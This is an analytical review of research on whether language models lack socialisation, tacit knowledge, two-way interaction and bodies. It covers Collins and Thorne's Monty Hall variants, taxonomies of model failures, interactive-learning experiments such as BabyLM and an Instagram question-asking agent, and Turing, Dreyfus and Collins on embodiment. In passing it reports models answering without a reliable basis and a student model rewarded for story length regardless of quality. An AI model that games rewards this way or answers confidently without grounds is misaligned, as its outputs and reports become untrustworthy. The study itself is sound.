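Evidence has to come from cases where members of a group can do something that someone who has only read the group's writing cannot. Collins and Thorne propose a case from physics. Some years ago, Collins sent a small group of gravitational wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of the detectors. The paper looked professional, and one respondent said the professor knew how to write a scientific paper. But the physicists recognised it as fringe science and decided not to study it further.

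When Collins asked why, they said that they had never heard of the journal or the author, that the author had achieved little, and that the journal and the paper kept citing the same small circle. They also thought the paper was a typical cranky attack on relativity, of a kind whose time had passed. Collins added his own explanation, that their training had directed their attention elsewhere. He and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements almost entirely by talking within small, closed groups, which language models cannot access.

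Several of these reasons do leave traces in writing, however. A model could learn about a journal's poor reputation, or an author's lack of citations, from the published record. Collins and Thorne concede that models might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria". They reply that a purely statistical filter would exclude every radical idea at the outset, whereas physicists know that they might be missing an unknown Einstein and sometimes make exceptions. When Joe Weber, a pioneer of the field, claimed that his detectors were orders of magnitude more sensitive than anyone had believed, his colleagues considered the claim because he had earned their respect. Belonging to a field does differ from counting citations in this respect, but Collins and Thorne do not report giving the fringe paper to a model to test how it would respond.

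The study of science understanding by Collins, Grote and colleagues comes closer to a direct test. They asked a panel of unnamed models to write up, for a physics journal, an imaginary detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses about to merge with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that the detector could not have identified such a system, because the signal's frequency would be too low for the templates physicists compare signals with.

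Yet the limit on the mass of neutron stars is in textbooks, so a lack of conversation with physicists doesn't explain why a model missed it. The model may have just been following the instruction to write a paper. The point about the templates is more likely to be insiders' knowledge, and Collins and his colleagues admit that composing the prompt took quite a bit of expertise. The standard GPT-5.1 model did well on more ordinary questions. Two physicists scored its answers to five questions about the fine structure constant, a number that measures the strength of electromagnetism, between 6 and 10 out of 10.

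### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne adapted the well-known Monty Hall problem to find out what happens when a question is new. In the problem, a game show host offers a contestant three boxes, one containing a car and two containing goats. The contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to B.

Box A had a 1/3 chance of holding the car, and that chance hasn't changed, because the host could always open another box with a goat in it. Box B therefore has the remaining 2/3 chance, so a contestant who wants the car should switch.

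In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still recommended switching, although the contestant could have seen the car. About a year later, models were getting this version right. Collins and Thorne do not think the models had become better at reasoning. They suppose that the models had learned from online discussions of Fraser's version, or that developers had added the correction by hand.

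In April 2025 they tried a variation that nobody had discussed. The survivors of an apocalypse play the game with the same car and goats, and the contestant must decide whether to switch. If a goat is now worth more than a car, the contestant should stay with A, which has a 2/3 chance of holding a goat, compared with 1/3 for B. Asking for C would be even better, because its goat is already visible.

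All 20 models in the panel advised switching to B. They included GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 and a version of Claude. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that it might change what the contestant wanted. Collins and Thorne also explained the original puzzle to a group of people and asked them the new question. They discarded four of the 14 replies. The other ten people all raised the possibility that a goat would be worth more, and one who chose correctly said the question was "about context". Some of the ten got the probabilities wrong.

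The comparison slightly favours the people. Two of the discarded replies said only "yes" and "no", and may have come from respondents who never thought about the goat. Those who had just heard the standard solution may also have wondered why the question mentioned an apocalypse, though asking why someone mentioned something is a large part of understanding people. Still, ten out of 14 is far more than none out of 20.

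It is harder to say what caused the difference. The training text must state many times that goats give milk and cars need petrol, and this is hardly tacit knowledge, but the models failed to apply it to the question. Collins and Thorne describe a mechanism that would explain this without reference to childhood. When a standard answer dominates the written record, a model may give it even though a detail of the question has made it absurd, which they call overshadowing, a term from machine learning research. They cite Nikhil Anand, who told GPT-4o that a dead cat had been put in a box with a radioactive isotope and asked how likely it was to be alive the next day. The model replied "50%", as in Schrödinger's paradox, which starts with a live cat. Anand also asked how a farmer and a goat could cross a river in a boat that holds them both, and the model gave a plan with several trips.

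Collins and Thorne accept that the apocalypse result could be another case of overshadowing. If so, the models erred because they had read one puzzle too often, and a model brought up in a family might make the same mistake.

Their explanation does not cover one result in their own paper. Once ChatGPT could solve the version with glass doors, Collins invented another in which the doors were opaque but the goats had defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT solved it perfectly. Presumably nobody had published that version, and Collins and Thorne admit that how the model managed it "remains a puzzle".

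They do not report testing the apocalypse question on any model later than April 2025, so we cannot tell from their result whether newer models still overlook the goat. They expected models to improve within a year or two, once people had read and discussed the paper. But this prediction makes their theory difficult to refute, because they can attribute a new model's failure to a lack of socialisation and its success to people having written the answer down. They acknowledge that architecture, scale and training can bring real improvements, and claim only that one class of apparent improvements comes from what people have written. To separate the two kinds of improvement, someone would have to keep variations of the question unpublished and test each new model on them.

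### Thirteen kinds of failure

In June 2026 Collins and Thorne, with Rob Evans and Paul Newbury, published *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge*, which classifies language models' failures into 13 kinds and gives an example of each. Three concern reflexivity, roughly the ability to assess one's own knowledge before making a claim. Four concern how models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. The paper traces all 13 to one main cause, the sources from which models get their information.

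A paper from Cardiff Metropolitan University singles out the "response imperative", a tendency to produce an answer whether or not there is a reliable basis for one. Most people who have used a chatbot will recognise this tendency, but it is less clear whether it comes from the lack of a childhood. Changing the reward was enough to alter how readily Cursor's programming model asked a question instead of making an edit, and the same may be true of how readily a chatbot admits ignorance.

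A single example can show that a kind of failure occurs, but not how common it is or whether the next model will share it. The university's release names only ChatGPT and gives no rates. The classification is most useful as a list of failures to look for, and the claim that they have one cause needs separate evidence.

### How much of a group's life gets into writing

Critics can accept most of what Collins says about people and still doubt that a system that learns by reading misses so much. Besides their conclusions, groups write down complaints, corrections, jokes and arguments about what counts as rude, and much of this concerns cases their rules did not foresee. A model can predict the next word better if it tracks who is writing and for whom, because a surgeon and a line cook continue the same sentence differently. Tracking this gives the model some of the structure that Collins finds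 in nested groups, even if the text arrives in no particular order. Collins and Thorne themselves think that neural networks come much closer to being embedded in human society than earlier AI did, and count this as a success for the sociology of knowledge.

Some philosophers attribute tacit knowledge to the models. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), Budding uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, under which a system has tacit knowledge if it contains implicitly represented rules that causally affect its behaviour. She argues that language models can meet this definition, although Davies denied that neural networks could. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) contrasts her view with Collins and Thorne's and, like them, locates collective tacit knowledge in communities. Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions, since Budding's concerns the internal structure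 of a network and Collins's concerns membership of a group. A model might well contain an implicit rule for when cooks call "behind" without belonging to a community of cooks.

An experiment on teaching bears more directly on what can be put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compared responses to students' mistakes, most of them written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's responses were better when it was given an account of what expert teachers tacitly know. Language models wrote some of these accounts, using three methods, and with accounts from two of the three, GPT-4o's responses were significantly better than the experts' own. In one example, GPT-4o gave away the answer when it had no account, and only restated the problem when it relied on the experts' best attempt to explain what they knew.

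This counts against the idea that a machine that works with text cannot acquire tacit knowledge. It is less of a problem for Collins, who has always held that relational tacit knowledge can be made explicit. A teacher may fail to mention that a hint works better than the answer only because it seems too obvious. If a model can put that into words, it has stated something experts could have told us with a little more prompting. A judgement like the baker's would be a harder test, because what counts as acceptable depends on a community and keeps changing.

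A referee objected that Collins's 2024 paper was already out of date, and anyone who relies on examples of failure will face the same objection. In the *Synthese* paper, Collins and Thorne reply to the general charge that they are comparing how people and machines come to be able to do things, so small technical advances and differences in test scores do not affect the comparison. Describing themselves as analysts rather than prophets, they add that critics who accepted the industry's predictions would have to give up and wait while human-like intelligence remained "just around the corner".

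The reply is reasonable, but if better scores do not show that a model has been socialised, a wrong answer about a goat does not show that it hasn't been. The models available one spring may fail because of their size, their training or a puzzle that is too familiar. To support Collins's conclusion, a failure would have to persist across generations of models, on questions where people who belong to the relevant group do well and people who have only read about it do badly. Without that comparison between people, we cannot tell whether models fail because they are machines or because they have only read about the group.

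### Libraries that answer back

It may be a mistake to ask whether a language model has been socialised. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025) that we should compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies rather than with intelligent agents. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, losing most of the detail. A large model similarly condenses text and pictures, and also lets people rearrange what it has condensed. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

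A cultural technology such as a library catalogue is not something that can be socialised. Farrell and his co-authors, who include the psychologist Alison Gopnik, point out that people and other animals perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it and form new goals, and that cultural technologies are useful only because people can do these things. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day do the same, but in 2025 they thought all such systems were very far from it.

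Farrell and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Collins and Thorne's, who also locate the intelligence in the people rather than the models, but they do so without a theory of childhood. They expect large models to be most accurate in situations that are common in the training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. That would explain the good marks on the fine structure constant and the bad advice about the goat, whatever one thinks about primary socialisation.

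The comparison fits a model that has only been pretrained, but it fits Cursor's model less well, because that model keeps changing as programmers react to its edits. Farrell and his colleagues could extend the comparison to cover this, since they count human ratings as part of the technology and a market also responds to its users. But Cursor's model is more like an apprentice than a catalogue in that it changes its behaviour when people object to it.

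## What two-way exchange adds to watching and reading

When a cook corrects an apprentice, the apprentice receives information and also takes part in an exchange, and it is hard to tell which of the two helps the apprentice learn. To separate them, suppose a head chef spends a morning correcting one robot while an identical robot next door hears every word over a loudspeaker. When the chef says "gentler", the first robot has just torn its dough, but the second may be folding well. If the first robot makes better bread by the end of the day, the exchange added something beyond the words. If both do equally well, the exchange only delivered the words, and a good recording could replace it.

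Few studies include anything like the second robot. The comparison group usually gets less information than the group that interacts, or different information, so that difference could also explain why the interacting group does better.

### Four ways an exchange could help

A teacher can fit the lesson to the mistakes a learner is making now. The best-known form of this idea is the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of problems a learner can solve with help but not alone. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) review evidence that parents correct some of a child's errors, such as leaving out the subject of a sentence, more often than others.

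A lesson can also adapt without a human teacher. *The impact of poverty on the development of brain networks* describes a study that trained Japanese speakers to hear the difference between "r" and "l", which they often cannot hear. Some participants started with easy examples and got harder ones as they improved, while others had difficult examples throughout. Some people in each group were also told whether their answers were right. Everyone made progress except those who had difficult examples and no feedback. Either adaptive difficulty or feedback was enough for people to improve, and a simple program could provide both.

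A learner can also choose what to ask. As Strachey pointed out about textbooks, a reader who gets stuck can only hope that the next page deals with the problem, but a new cook can ask whether delivery drivers count. Computer scientists study a version of this called active learning, in which a program picks examples for people to label, often those whose labels it predicts with the least confidence.

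In a two-way exchange, teacher and learner can attend to the same thing, each aware that the other is doing so. The psychologist Michael Tomasello studied how infants start doing this at around nine months, when they also begin to point and imitate. *The SocialAI school* turns his findings into tests for software agents in a simple grid world. A failed reach can also become a request if somebody responds to it. Proudfoot describes a robot toddler, Diego-san, that learned to make vigorous movements when an object was far away and its mother was present. Its designer, Javier Movellan, calls this "the very beginning of gesturing".

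Finally, a teacher can signal that a lesson is under way, an idea associated with the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely. The chef catches the apprentice's eye, says her name and folds more slowly than usual. This helps the apprentice separate the technique from incidental habits, such as the chef's humming. A presenter on film can also look into the camera and slow down, so a recording may preserve these signals. However, a recording cannot adapt the lesson to the learner or answer her questions, because both depend on what she does.

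### Infants and Mandarin speakers

Infants under six months old can distinguish speech sounds from many languages, but between six and twelve months they lose this ability for contrasts that their own language does not use. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues tested whether contact with a foreign language could reverse the loss. According to *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception*, infants learning English had 12 sessions of Mandarin between nine and ten months. Some met Mandarin speakers in person, while others received the same training as video with sound or as sound alone. At 10 to 11 months, only the infants who had met the speakers could distinguish the Mandarin sounds.

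The recordings presented much the same Mandarin, so the experiment controls for information better than most. But besides responding, a live speaker is physically present and can look where the infant is looking or hold out a toy. An infant may also pay more attention to a person than to a screen. To test whether the exchange itself mattered, the experiment would have needed another group with a live speaker who didn't react to the infants.

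*Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* cites an earlier case that supports the same conclusion. Deaf parents tried without success to teach their hearing children spoken English through television. But people on television rarely talk about what is in the child's living room, so these children lacked useful information as well as someone to talk with.

Other studies limit how far the Mandarin result extends. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing* reports that infants of eight to ten months regained sensitivity to the faces of another race after watching videos daily for three weeks. Infants of 12 months regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home, even though the researchers had told parents not to draw attention to the music. Words seem harder to learn this way. Infants who watched Baby Einstein videos learned the featured words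 only if a parent interacted with them, though the parents presumably also repeated the words.

Infants learn some things about speech just by hearing it. *Theta brain rhythms index perceptual narrowing in infant speech perception* describes a social and a computational influence on phonetic learning. The computational influence, a sensitivity to how often different sounds occur, begins to weaken as early as ten months. Kuhl's infants were about that age, so a live speaker may have mattered more to them than she would have a few months earlier. This is a guess, but it would explain why exposure alone is sometimes enough for infants to learn.

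*Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes an experiment on babbling that is closer to the case of the two robots. Mothers responded to their nine-month-olds' babbling with either a vowel or a word that alternated consonants and vowels. Other infants heard recordings of the mothers' responses that were out of step with their own babbling. When mothers responded in time, infants who heard vowels produced more vowels, and infants who heard words produced more syllables with a consonant and a vowel. The infants who heard the recordings did not change in this way.

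Both groups heard similar sounds, so the sounds alone cannot explain the difference. Timing is the more likely cause, although recorded voices may also be less engaging than live ones. Timing is also a kind of information, because a reply that comes straight after a babble shows the infant which of its own sounds produced an effect. A recording made in advance cannot contain this information. The robot next door lacks it too, since it picks up the word "gentler" but cannot tell which fold the chef means. Exchange and information are therefore partly inseparable, because some information exists only when the learner acts and somebody responds.

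### An agent that asked strangers about their photographs

In early research on machines that learn from people, the people often taught by giving rewards. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal reported in 2006 that human teachers used rewards to guide a learning agent's next action as well as to give feedback on its last one. An algorithm that treats every reward as feedback on the last action will misinterpret those meant as guidance.

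Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, avoided explicit rewards. Their agent posted questions under people's photographs on Instagram, such as "What type of flowers are those?", and introduced itself as a computer science research project. Paid workers checked every question first. If someone answered, the answer went into the training data of a vision model that answers questions about pictures. The agent then adjusted its choice of questions to increase

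R = α × R(interaction) + (1 − α) × R(knowledge),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The interaction term was an estimate of how likely people were to give an informative answer, which the agent learned from its earlier successes and failures. The knowledge term was high when the vision model was unsure. Over eight months, Krishna and colleagues compared this agent with others, including two that each used only one of the terms.

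| What the agent aimed for | Answers from people | Effect on the vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms | About 70,000 from 236,000 questions; the response rate rose from 22% to 33% | Accuracy reached 39.4% |
| Knowledge only | About 30,000 from 274,893 questions, with a falling response rate | Accuracy levelled off at 31.4% |
| Interaction only | The highest response rate | No improvement, because it kept asking about colours and the time of day |

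The agent that aimed only for knowledge asked long, difficult questions, such as whether some tools were for left-handed or right-handed people. The agent that used both terms moved towards questions about materials and colours and away from counting and "why" questions. Its response rate ended not far below the 37% for questions that human editors had improved.

The exchange helped the agent obtain answers. But when Krishna and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of answers received, the agent with both terms did no better than the one that pursued only knowledge, so its advantage came from getting more answers. An identical vision model could presumably learn as much from the same 70,000 questions and answers without asking anyone anything. Krishna and colleagues did not train one, but training different networks on the same data set is routine, and the vision model's training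 did not depend on having asked the questions itself.

The agent's data raised accuracy from 18.1% to 39.4%, whereas the same number of labels from existing data sets raised it from 11.2% to 17.5%. However, the two sets of data differed in content as well as in how they were gathered. The test also used pictures from social media, which gave data from social media an advantage, and the two models started at different accuracies.

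Each exchange was also very short. The agent learned by asking a great many people single questions, and it could not follow up when an answer was vague. More recent systems such as Cursor's Composer learn from users' reactions on a larger scale, but their users choose the topic.

### Copying a partner who then leaves

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained agents to learn a route by watching an expert. In a simulated landscape, an agent earned a point for each coloured sphere it entered in the right order and lost a point for each wrong one. The order changed every episode, and the agent wasn't told it. With five spheres, an agent that picked an order at random had a 1 in 12 chance of being right. During training, the expert was a bot scripted with the correct order, and it was present only some of the time.

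Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much an agent took from the expert with the formula

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E.

E is the expert's score, and the A terms are the agent's scores when the expert is present for the whole episode, none of it, or the first half. An agent might score nothing alone and be able to follow the expert but not remember what the expert did. It would score E when the expert stays throughout and half of E when the expert leaves halfway, so its CT would be 0.75. An agent that follows perfectly and continues just as well after the expert leaves gets 1.

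The best agents remembered the expert's route after the expert had gone. In one test the expert left after 900 time steps, and the agents kept scoring well for several more periods of the same length. They did this in landscapes they had not seen in training, after demonstrations by a human player as well as by bots, and without any change to their weights. The spheres can be visited in either direction, so Bhoopchand and colleagues used the agents' direction to check that the route came from the expert. Over 1,000 trials, every circuit the agents completed went in the direction the expert had shown.

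These are good controls for whether the agent learned from its partner, but they don't test whether two-way exchange helps, because there wasn't any. The bots followed their scripts whatever the agent did, and the design did not require the human player to respond either. Bhoopchand and colleagues describe this as observational learning. The agent is like this report's apprentice watching a film of a chef, and the experiment shows how much the agent can learn that way.

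The experiment also gives some support to the idea that attention matters. During training, the agents also had to predict where the expert was. Without that task, they ignored the expert and scored nothing. This is only half of joint attention, because the expert paid no attention to the agents, but it was enough for them to learn a route.

The agent's mistakes show where a responsive partner might have helped. When the expert demonstrated a wrong order, the agent copied it and kept to it after the expert had gone, despite losing points. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to training with experts who were almost always right, and suggest including some bad ones. They also could not tell whether the agent had remembered the order of the spheres or just a path through the landscape, and propose testing this by moving the spheres as the expert leaves. A teacher who stayed could have corrected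 the agent by saying "no, the red one". Researchers have since let people correct robots in the middle of a task, which makes the exchange two-way. The human demonstrations all came from one member of the research team, so the results do not show how well the agents would copy people in general.

### Small language models with a teacher

Language is the area where researchers have tried hardest to replace some reading with interaction. By age 13, a child has come across between 100 million and a billion words, far fewer than a commercial language model processes. Some researchers suspect that children need fewer words partly because they learn through conversation.

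Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, tested what two-way exchange adds by training a small language model from random weights. The student model received the first five tokens of a sentence and tried to complete it. A teacher model, which had trained for ten times as many steps as the student would, completed the same sentence. A third model estimated how advanced each completion was, and the student got a reward for writing above the level expected at its stage. Every fourth training step worked this way, and the others used ordinary text prediction. Ma and colleagues also trained versions without the student's attempts, without the teacher's demonstrations, and without either.

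The table shows their results for common words, converted into training steps. The first column of figures gives the step at which the model was halfway to its best predictions of the words, and the second gives an average over stricter thresholds.

| Training | Steps to halfway | Steps, stricter average |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | about 870 | about 1,510 |
| Text and the student's attempts | about 790 | about 1,580 |
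| Text and the teacher's demonstrations | about 400 | about 1,410 |
| All three | about 130 | about 890 |

Attempts alone did almost nothing. Demonstrations helped, but they did not depend on what the student had written, because the teacher saw only the same five tokens. They were extra reading from a better-trained source, which the text-only model did not get. The fairest test of exchange therefore compares the last two rows, where both students had demonstrations but only one had its own attempts rewarded. The rewarded student was much faster here. But on a different collection of text, with words that children learn early, the student with demonstrations alone was faster on the stricter average, at about 930 steps against 1,290. So adding attempts and feedback to good examples can help, but not reliably.

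The BabyLM challenge is a yearly contest to train a language model on at most 100 million words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a new interaction track, added in 2025, in which the student model could also learn from a larger teacher model. The teacher could score the student's writing, comment on it or write new text in response, but it could not reveal its internal probabilities. Four participants entered ten models.

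The winner scored 37.6 overall, while the best of the organisers' text-only models, which also had a better design, scored 43.5. The organisers' GPT-2 model, which has the same architecture as the winning student but was trained on text alone, scored 36.2. The winner behaved more like people than this GPT-2 model did on measures such as reading times and the inflection of invented words (20.8 against 17.1), but did slightly worse on language tasks (54.4 against 55.4). Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as pretraining on text, though they expect interest in it to continue.

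Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) present the winning model in *Once Upon a Time* and make a much stronger claim for it. They calculate that a million words of interaction improved its storytelling as much as 410 million extra words of training text. Their student model generated 331,200 stories, all from the same fairy-tale opening, and a teacher model scored each one from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity. A student trained this way after 90 million words of text scored higher than one trained on 500 million words of text alone.

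The million-word total appears to leave out the stories the student wrote. Spread over 331,200 stories, it comes to about three words per story, which matches the number of marks the teacher gave each one. At up to 100 tokens each, the stories could have added up to 33 million tokens. The teacher that gave the rewards also did the final marking, so the student may have learned what this teacher scores highly. Most other test results barely changed, although the student's score for tracking objects as they move between boxes rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. No comparison model learned from stories the teacher had already marked, so the result does not show that the student needed to write its own.

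The reward shows how a student can go wrong. Apart from a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point, it was

R = [(s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/9 + 0.4 × L/100] / 1.4,

where the *s* terms are the three marks and L is the story's length in tokens. A worthless story of full length still earns 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. A student that had read only 20 million words before the interaction learned to write long stories, and the teacher gave them almost no marks. It was probably not yet able to write anything that deserved a better reward.

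Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, directly compared interaction with learning from fixed examples. They trained a small model on transcripts of children talking with their caregivers, then tried two ways of improving its replies. They trained some versions on pairs of replies, one appropriate and one chosen at random. Other versions generated their own replies to a caregiver and received rewards based on a teacher model. The starting model scored 64.3% on a test of telling a child's real reply from a random one. Training on pairs with real replies raised this to 68.4%, while the interactive versions scored between 60.6% and 63.7%.

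The test looked just like the pairs, which gave that method an advantage. The same study allows a fairer comparison with a version trained on pairs whose good replies came from the model that served as teacher in most of the interactive versions. It scored 64.9%, slightly higher than any interactive version. Neither method improved the model's grammar. Padovani and colleagues describe a similar outcome in earlier work by Nikolaus and Fourtassi, who rewarded a model for sentences that were unlikely to make a parent ask what the child meant. The model produced fewer ungrammatical sentences, but its results on standard grammar tests hardly changed.

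Salhan and colleagues tested Vygotsky's idea directly. At first, their student models often replied incoherently. When asked what it liked to do in summer, one repeated the question and then claimed that the months were getting both hotter and colder. A teacher model rewrote the students' replies, and training the students on both the original and rewritten versions made their later replies more grammatical and coherent. Also adjusting the teacher's language to the student's level brought only limited further gains. Fitting the lesson to the student may still help, because a teacher that rewrites a student's own reply is already responding to its mistakes. Students trained on fewer than 100 million words could not keep up a conversation well enough to benefit consistently.

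The interaction track lasted one year. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain that it attracted too few entries and that none beat the models in the main text-only track. Participants in 2026 may still use a teacher, but they compete in the same tracks as everyone else. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) lists only two English tracks and a multilingual one.

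All the teachers in these experiments were language models. Ma and colleagues say it would be impractical to recruit people to supervise a model over so many rounds. The weak results may therefore be due to the teachers as much as the method. A parent knows what the child can see and wants to be understood, while a teacher model mostly has a few lines of text to work from.

None of these experiments included a second student that read the corrections given to the first, although this would be easy to arrange with software. Kleine Buening and colleagues did train models on other models' conversations, and those models improved a little, but there was no matching model that had held the conversations itself to compare them with.

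## How limited senses and the lack of a body restrict learning

A language model has no eyes, hands or appetite, and no settled position in anyone's household or workplace. A learner can lack any one of these without lacking the others, and each absence has a different effect, though people tend to describe them all as not having a body.

A learner that lacks a sense misses evidence. If the kitchen robot had no microphone, it could read a transcript of the shift but could not tell whether a cook said "behind" as a warning or in anger. It would know norms about tone of voice only from descriptions, such as a novelist's "she snapped". Claude Opus 5 may be in much the same position, since Anthropic's summary of its training lists pictures but no audio.

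A learner that cannot act or move misses the chance to learn from its own mistakes. A ceiling camera could measure the distance between cooks and learn that they stand closer together in a narrow passage than at the staff table. It could not step too close to a cook and see her step back. Social interaction does not require movement, because a learner can also provoke responses with words, but people react in some ways only when someone physically stands or moves in the wrong place.

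Many norms matter because people have bodily needs and are vulnerable. Suppose the cooks share a meal before opening, and nobody takes a second helping until the last cook has eaten. A robot that doesn't eat can follow this rule perfectly, but it gives up nothing by doing so. It might also be slower to see that the rule matters more after a ten-hour shift, even if it has read about hunger. This is the hardest of the four losses to measure, because a learner can describe a need well without having it.

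Finally, a machine may lack a recognised place among people. If the cooks regard the robot as equipment, they will reach across it, offer it nothing to eat and take no offence at its tone. The robot would then receive few of the corrections that a new colleague gets. Better sensors would not help, because the obstacle is how the cooks treat it.

### The coal scuttle and Helen Keller

In 1948 Turing thought the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine was to replace every part of a man with machinery, including cameras, microphones, loudspeakers and wheels. The machine would roam the countryside and find things out for itself. According to Proudfoot, some of his colleagues expected a robot that would "live on twigs and scrap iron". Turing dropped the plan as too slow and impracticable. He also observed that even this machine would have no contact with food, sex or sport, so he did not expect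 cameras and wheels to give it human interests.

Turing preferred to start with a "brain" that had at most organs of sight, speech and hearing. In 1950 he conceded that a teacher could not treat it exactly like a normal child, since nobody could ask it to go out and fill the coal scuttle. A child sent for coal learns how heavy it is, how dirty it makes her hands, and that members of a household do chores for one another. Turing did not discuss these lessons. He cited Helen Keller's education as evidence that two-way communication by any means was enough.

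Keller lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled words into her hand, and Keller first grasped what the spelling was for when Sullivan spelled "water" while water from a pump ran over her other hand. Keller received words one letter at a time, through a channel as narrow as Turing's argument requires, but she felt the water directly. She could also taste, smell and walk about, and she lived in a family. Her case is good evidence that a learner can do without sight and hearing, but we can infer little from it about a learner that receives only the letters.

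Turing had been more doubtful in 1948, when he was choosing fields in which a machine without a body might do well. He called learning languages the "most human" of them, but it seemed to him to depend too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible. Models trained only on text now write fluent English, so his forecast was wrong. But Turing was thinking of a machine that people would teach, and these models had far more language to learn from than any pupil. The quantity of text may make up for the missing senses, because the people who wrote it could see and move. Turing's doubt may still be justified for a machine that has to learn from as little talk as a child hears.

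In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing praised his question-and-answer test for separating people's physical capacities from their intellectual ones. The interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the players, or demand practical demonstrations. Yet the first sample question is about the length of a player's hair, and a machine with no hair could give the sample reply, that the longest strands are about nine inches. The test therefore assumes that a machine can master talk about bodies without having one.

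### Dreyfus and the dog in the window

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus complained that AI researchers had adopted an old idea, which he traced from Plato to Descartes, that the body gets in the way of reason. He thought that intelligence depends on the body.

Twenty years later, in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) directed the argument at Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and his team were writing down the millions of everyday facts that people take for granted. One was that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is also in Washington. Lenat hoped that a program with enough such facts could read books and learn from them.

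The program would have to work out what pronouns refer to, as in Lenat's own example, "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Here "it" is the dog, but if the second sentence were "She pressed her nose up against it", "it" would be the window. Dreyfus thought readers work this out by imagining what they would feel and do in Mary's place. They know from moving around how to get closer to something behind a barrier. Words like "nearby" and "over there" also depend on where the speaker's body is.

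His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. To understand ordinary sentences and situations, one needs common sense.
2. Common sense consists largely of skills for dealing with things and people, rather than facts about them.
3. These skills rest on feelings, bodily capacities and a shared culture. A list of facts cannot replace them, because one needs the skill in order to tell which facts are relevant.
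4. A computer supplied only with facts and rules will therefore not understand what it reads.

Dreyfus supported the second step with an observation by the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu about societies in which people exchange gifts. The return gift has to be different and come later, because giving back an identical object at once amounts to a refusal. People brought up in such a society simply feel that the occasion calls for a certain kind of gift. Someone who has mastered the custom can even invent a new kind of gift that everyone afterwards recognises as right. The cooks do something similar with food. If Ana covers a colleague's shift and finds a cake at her station two days later, her colleague has judged the delay without consulting a rule.

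Current language models routinely handle sentences like the one about Mary, though nobody wrote rules for them to do so. These models are neural networks, which Dreyfus welcomed in 1992 as a more plausible alternative to facts and rules, while leaving open whether they could be intelligent. The third step of his argument combined two claims, that common sense is not a list of facts and that a learner needs a body to acquire it. The success of language models supports the first claim and, at least for understanding sentences, counts against the second, since the models learned to do this without bodies.

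### Collins and the lion cub

Collins and Dreyfus argued from the early 1990s until Dreyfus died in 2017 about how one acquires the tacit knowledge that both believed intelligence requires. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) accepted that a language depends on the bodies of the people who speak it, but denied that each speaker must have a body of that kind.

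Dreyfus and Collins both used Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Dreyfus argued that a lion would have no concept of a chair because its body cannot sit as ours does. Collins replied that the lion would lack the concept because most of its friends also have lions' bodies and interests. He argued that a cub with the potential for conversation would, if raised among people, learn to recognise chairs as it learned to talk, despite its "funny legs". English has a word for chairs because English speakers generally sit on them, but someone who has never sat on one can still learn the word.

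The best support for this comes from the way people divide up work. Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, points out that a specialist in a large physics project does perhaps one of its many jobs, but learns enough about the others through talk to coordinate with the people doing them. A project manager may do none of the jobs but still make sound practical decisions about all of them. Collins limits the claim to judgement, and accepts that nobody learns to ride a bicycle by talking about it. If he is right, a robot could learn from conversation that a cook is standing too close to a customer, but it would still need practice to get through a crowded kitchen without brushing against anyone.

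Collins (2008), in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, wrote that no machine will pass a well-designed Turing test unless someone finds a way to embed it in lived social life. He thought the machine would probably need no more than a minimal body, but added, "Exactly how minimal is still being worked out."

Evan Selinger, a philosopher who took Dreyfus's side, thought this way of putting the question was a mistake. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, argued that Collins misunderstood embodiment by treating the body as no more than the sum of its parts. The same objection applies to any list of things a machine lacks, because subtracting the senses one at a time may underestimate what they provide together. For example, fingertips reveal little about a loaf unless the hand can press it, and someone who can be hurt will read a raised voice differently from someone who can't.

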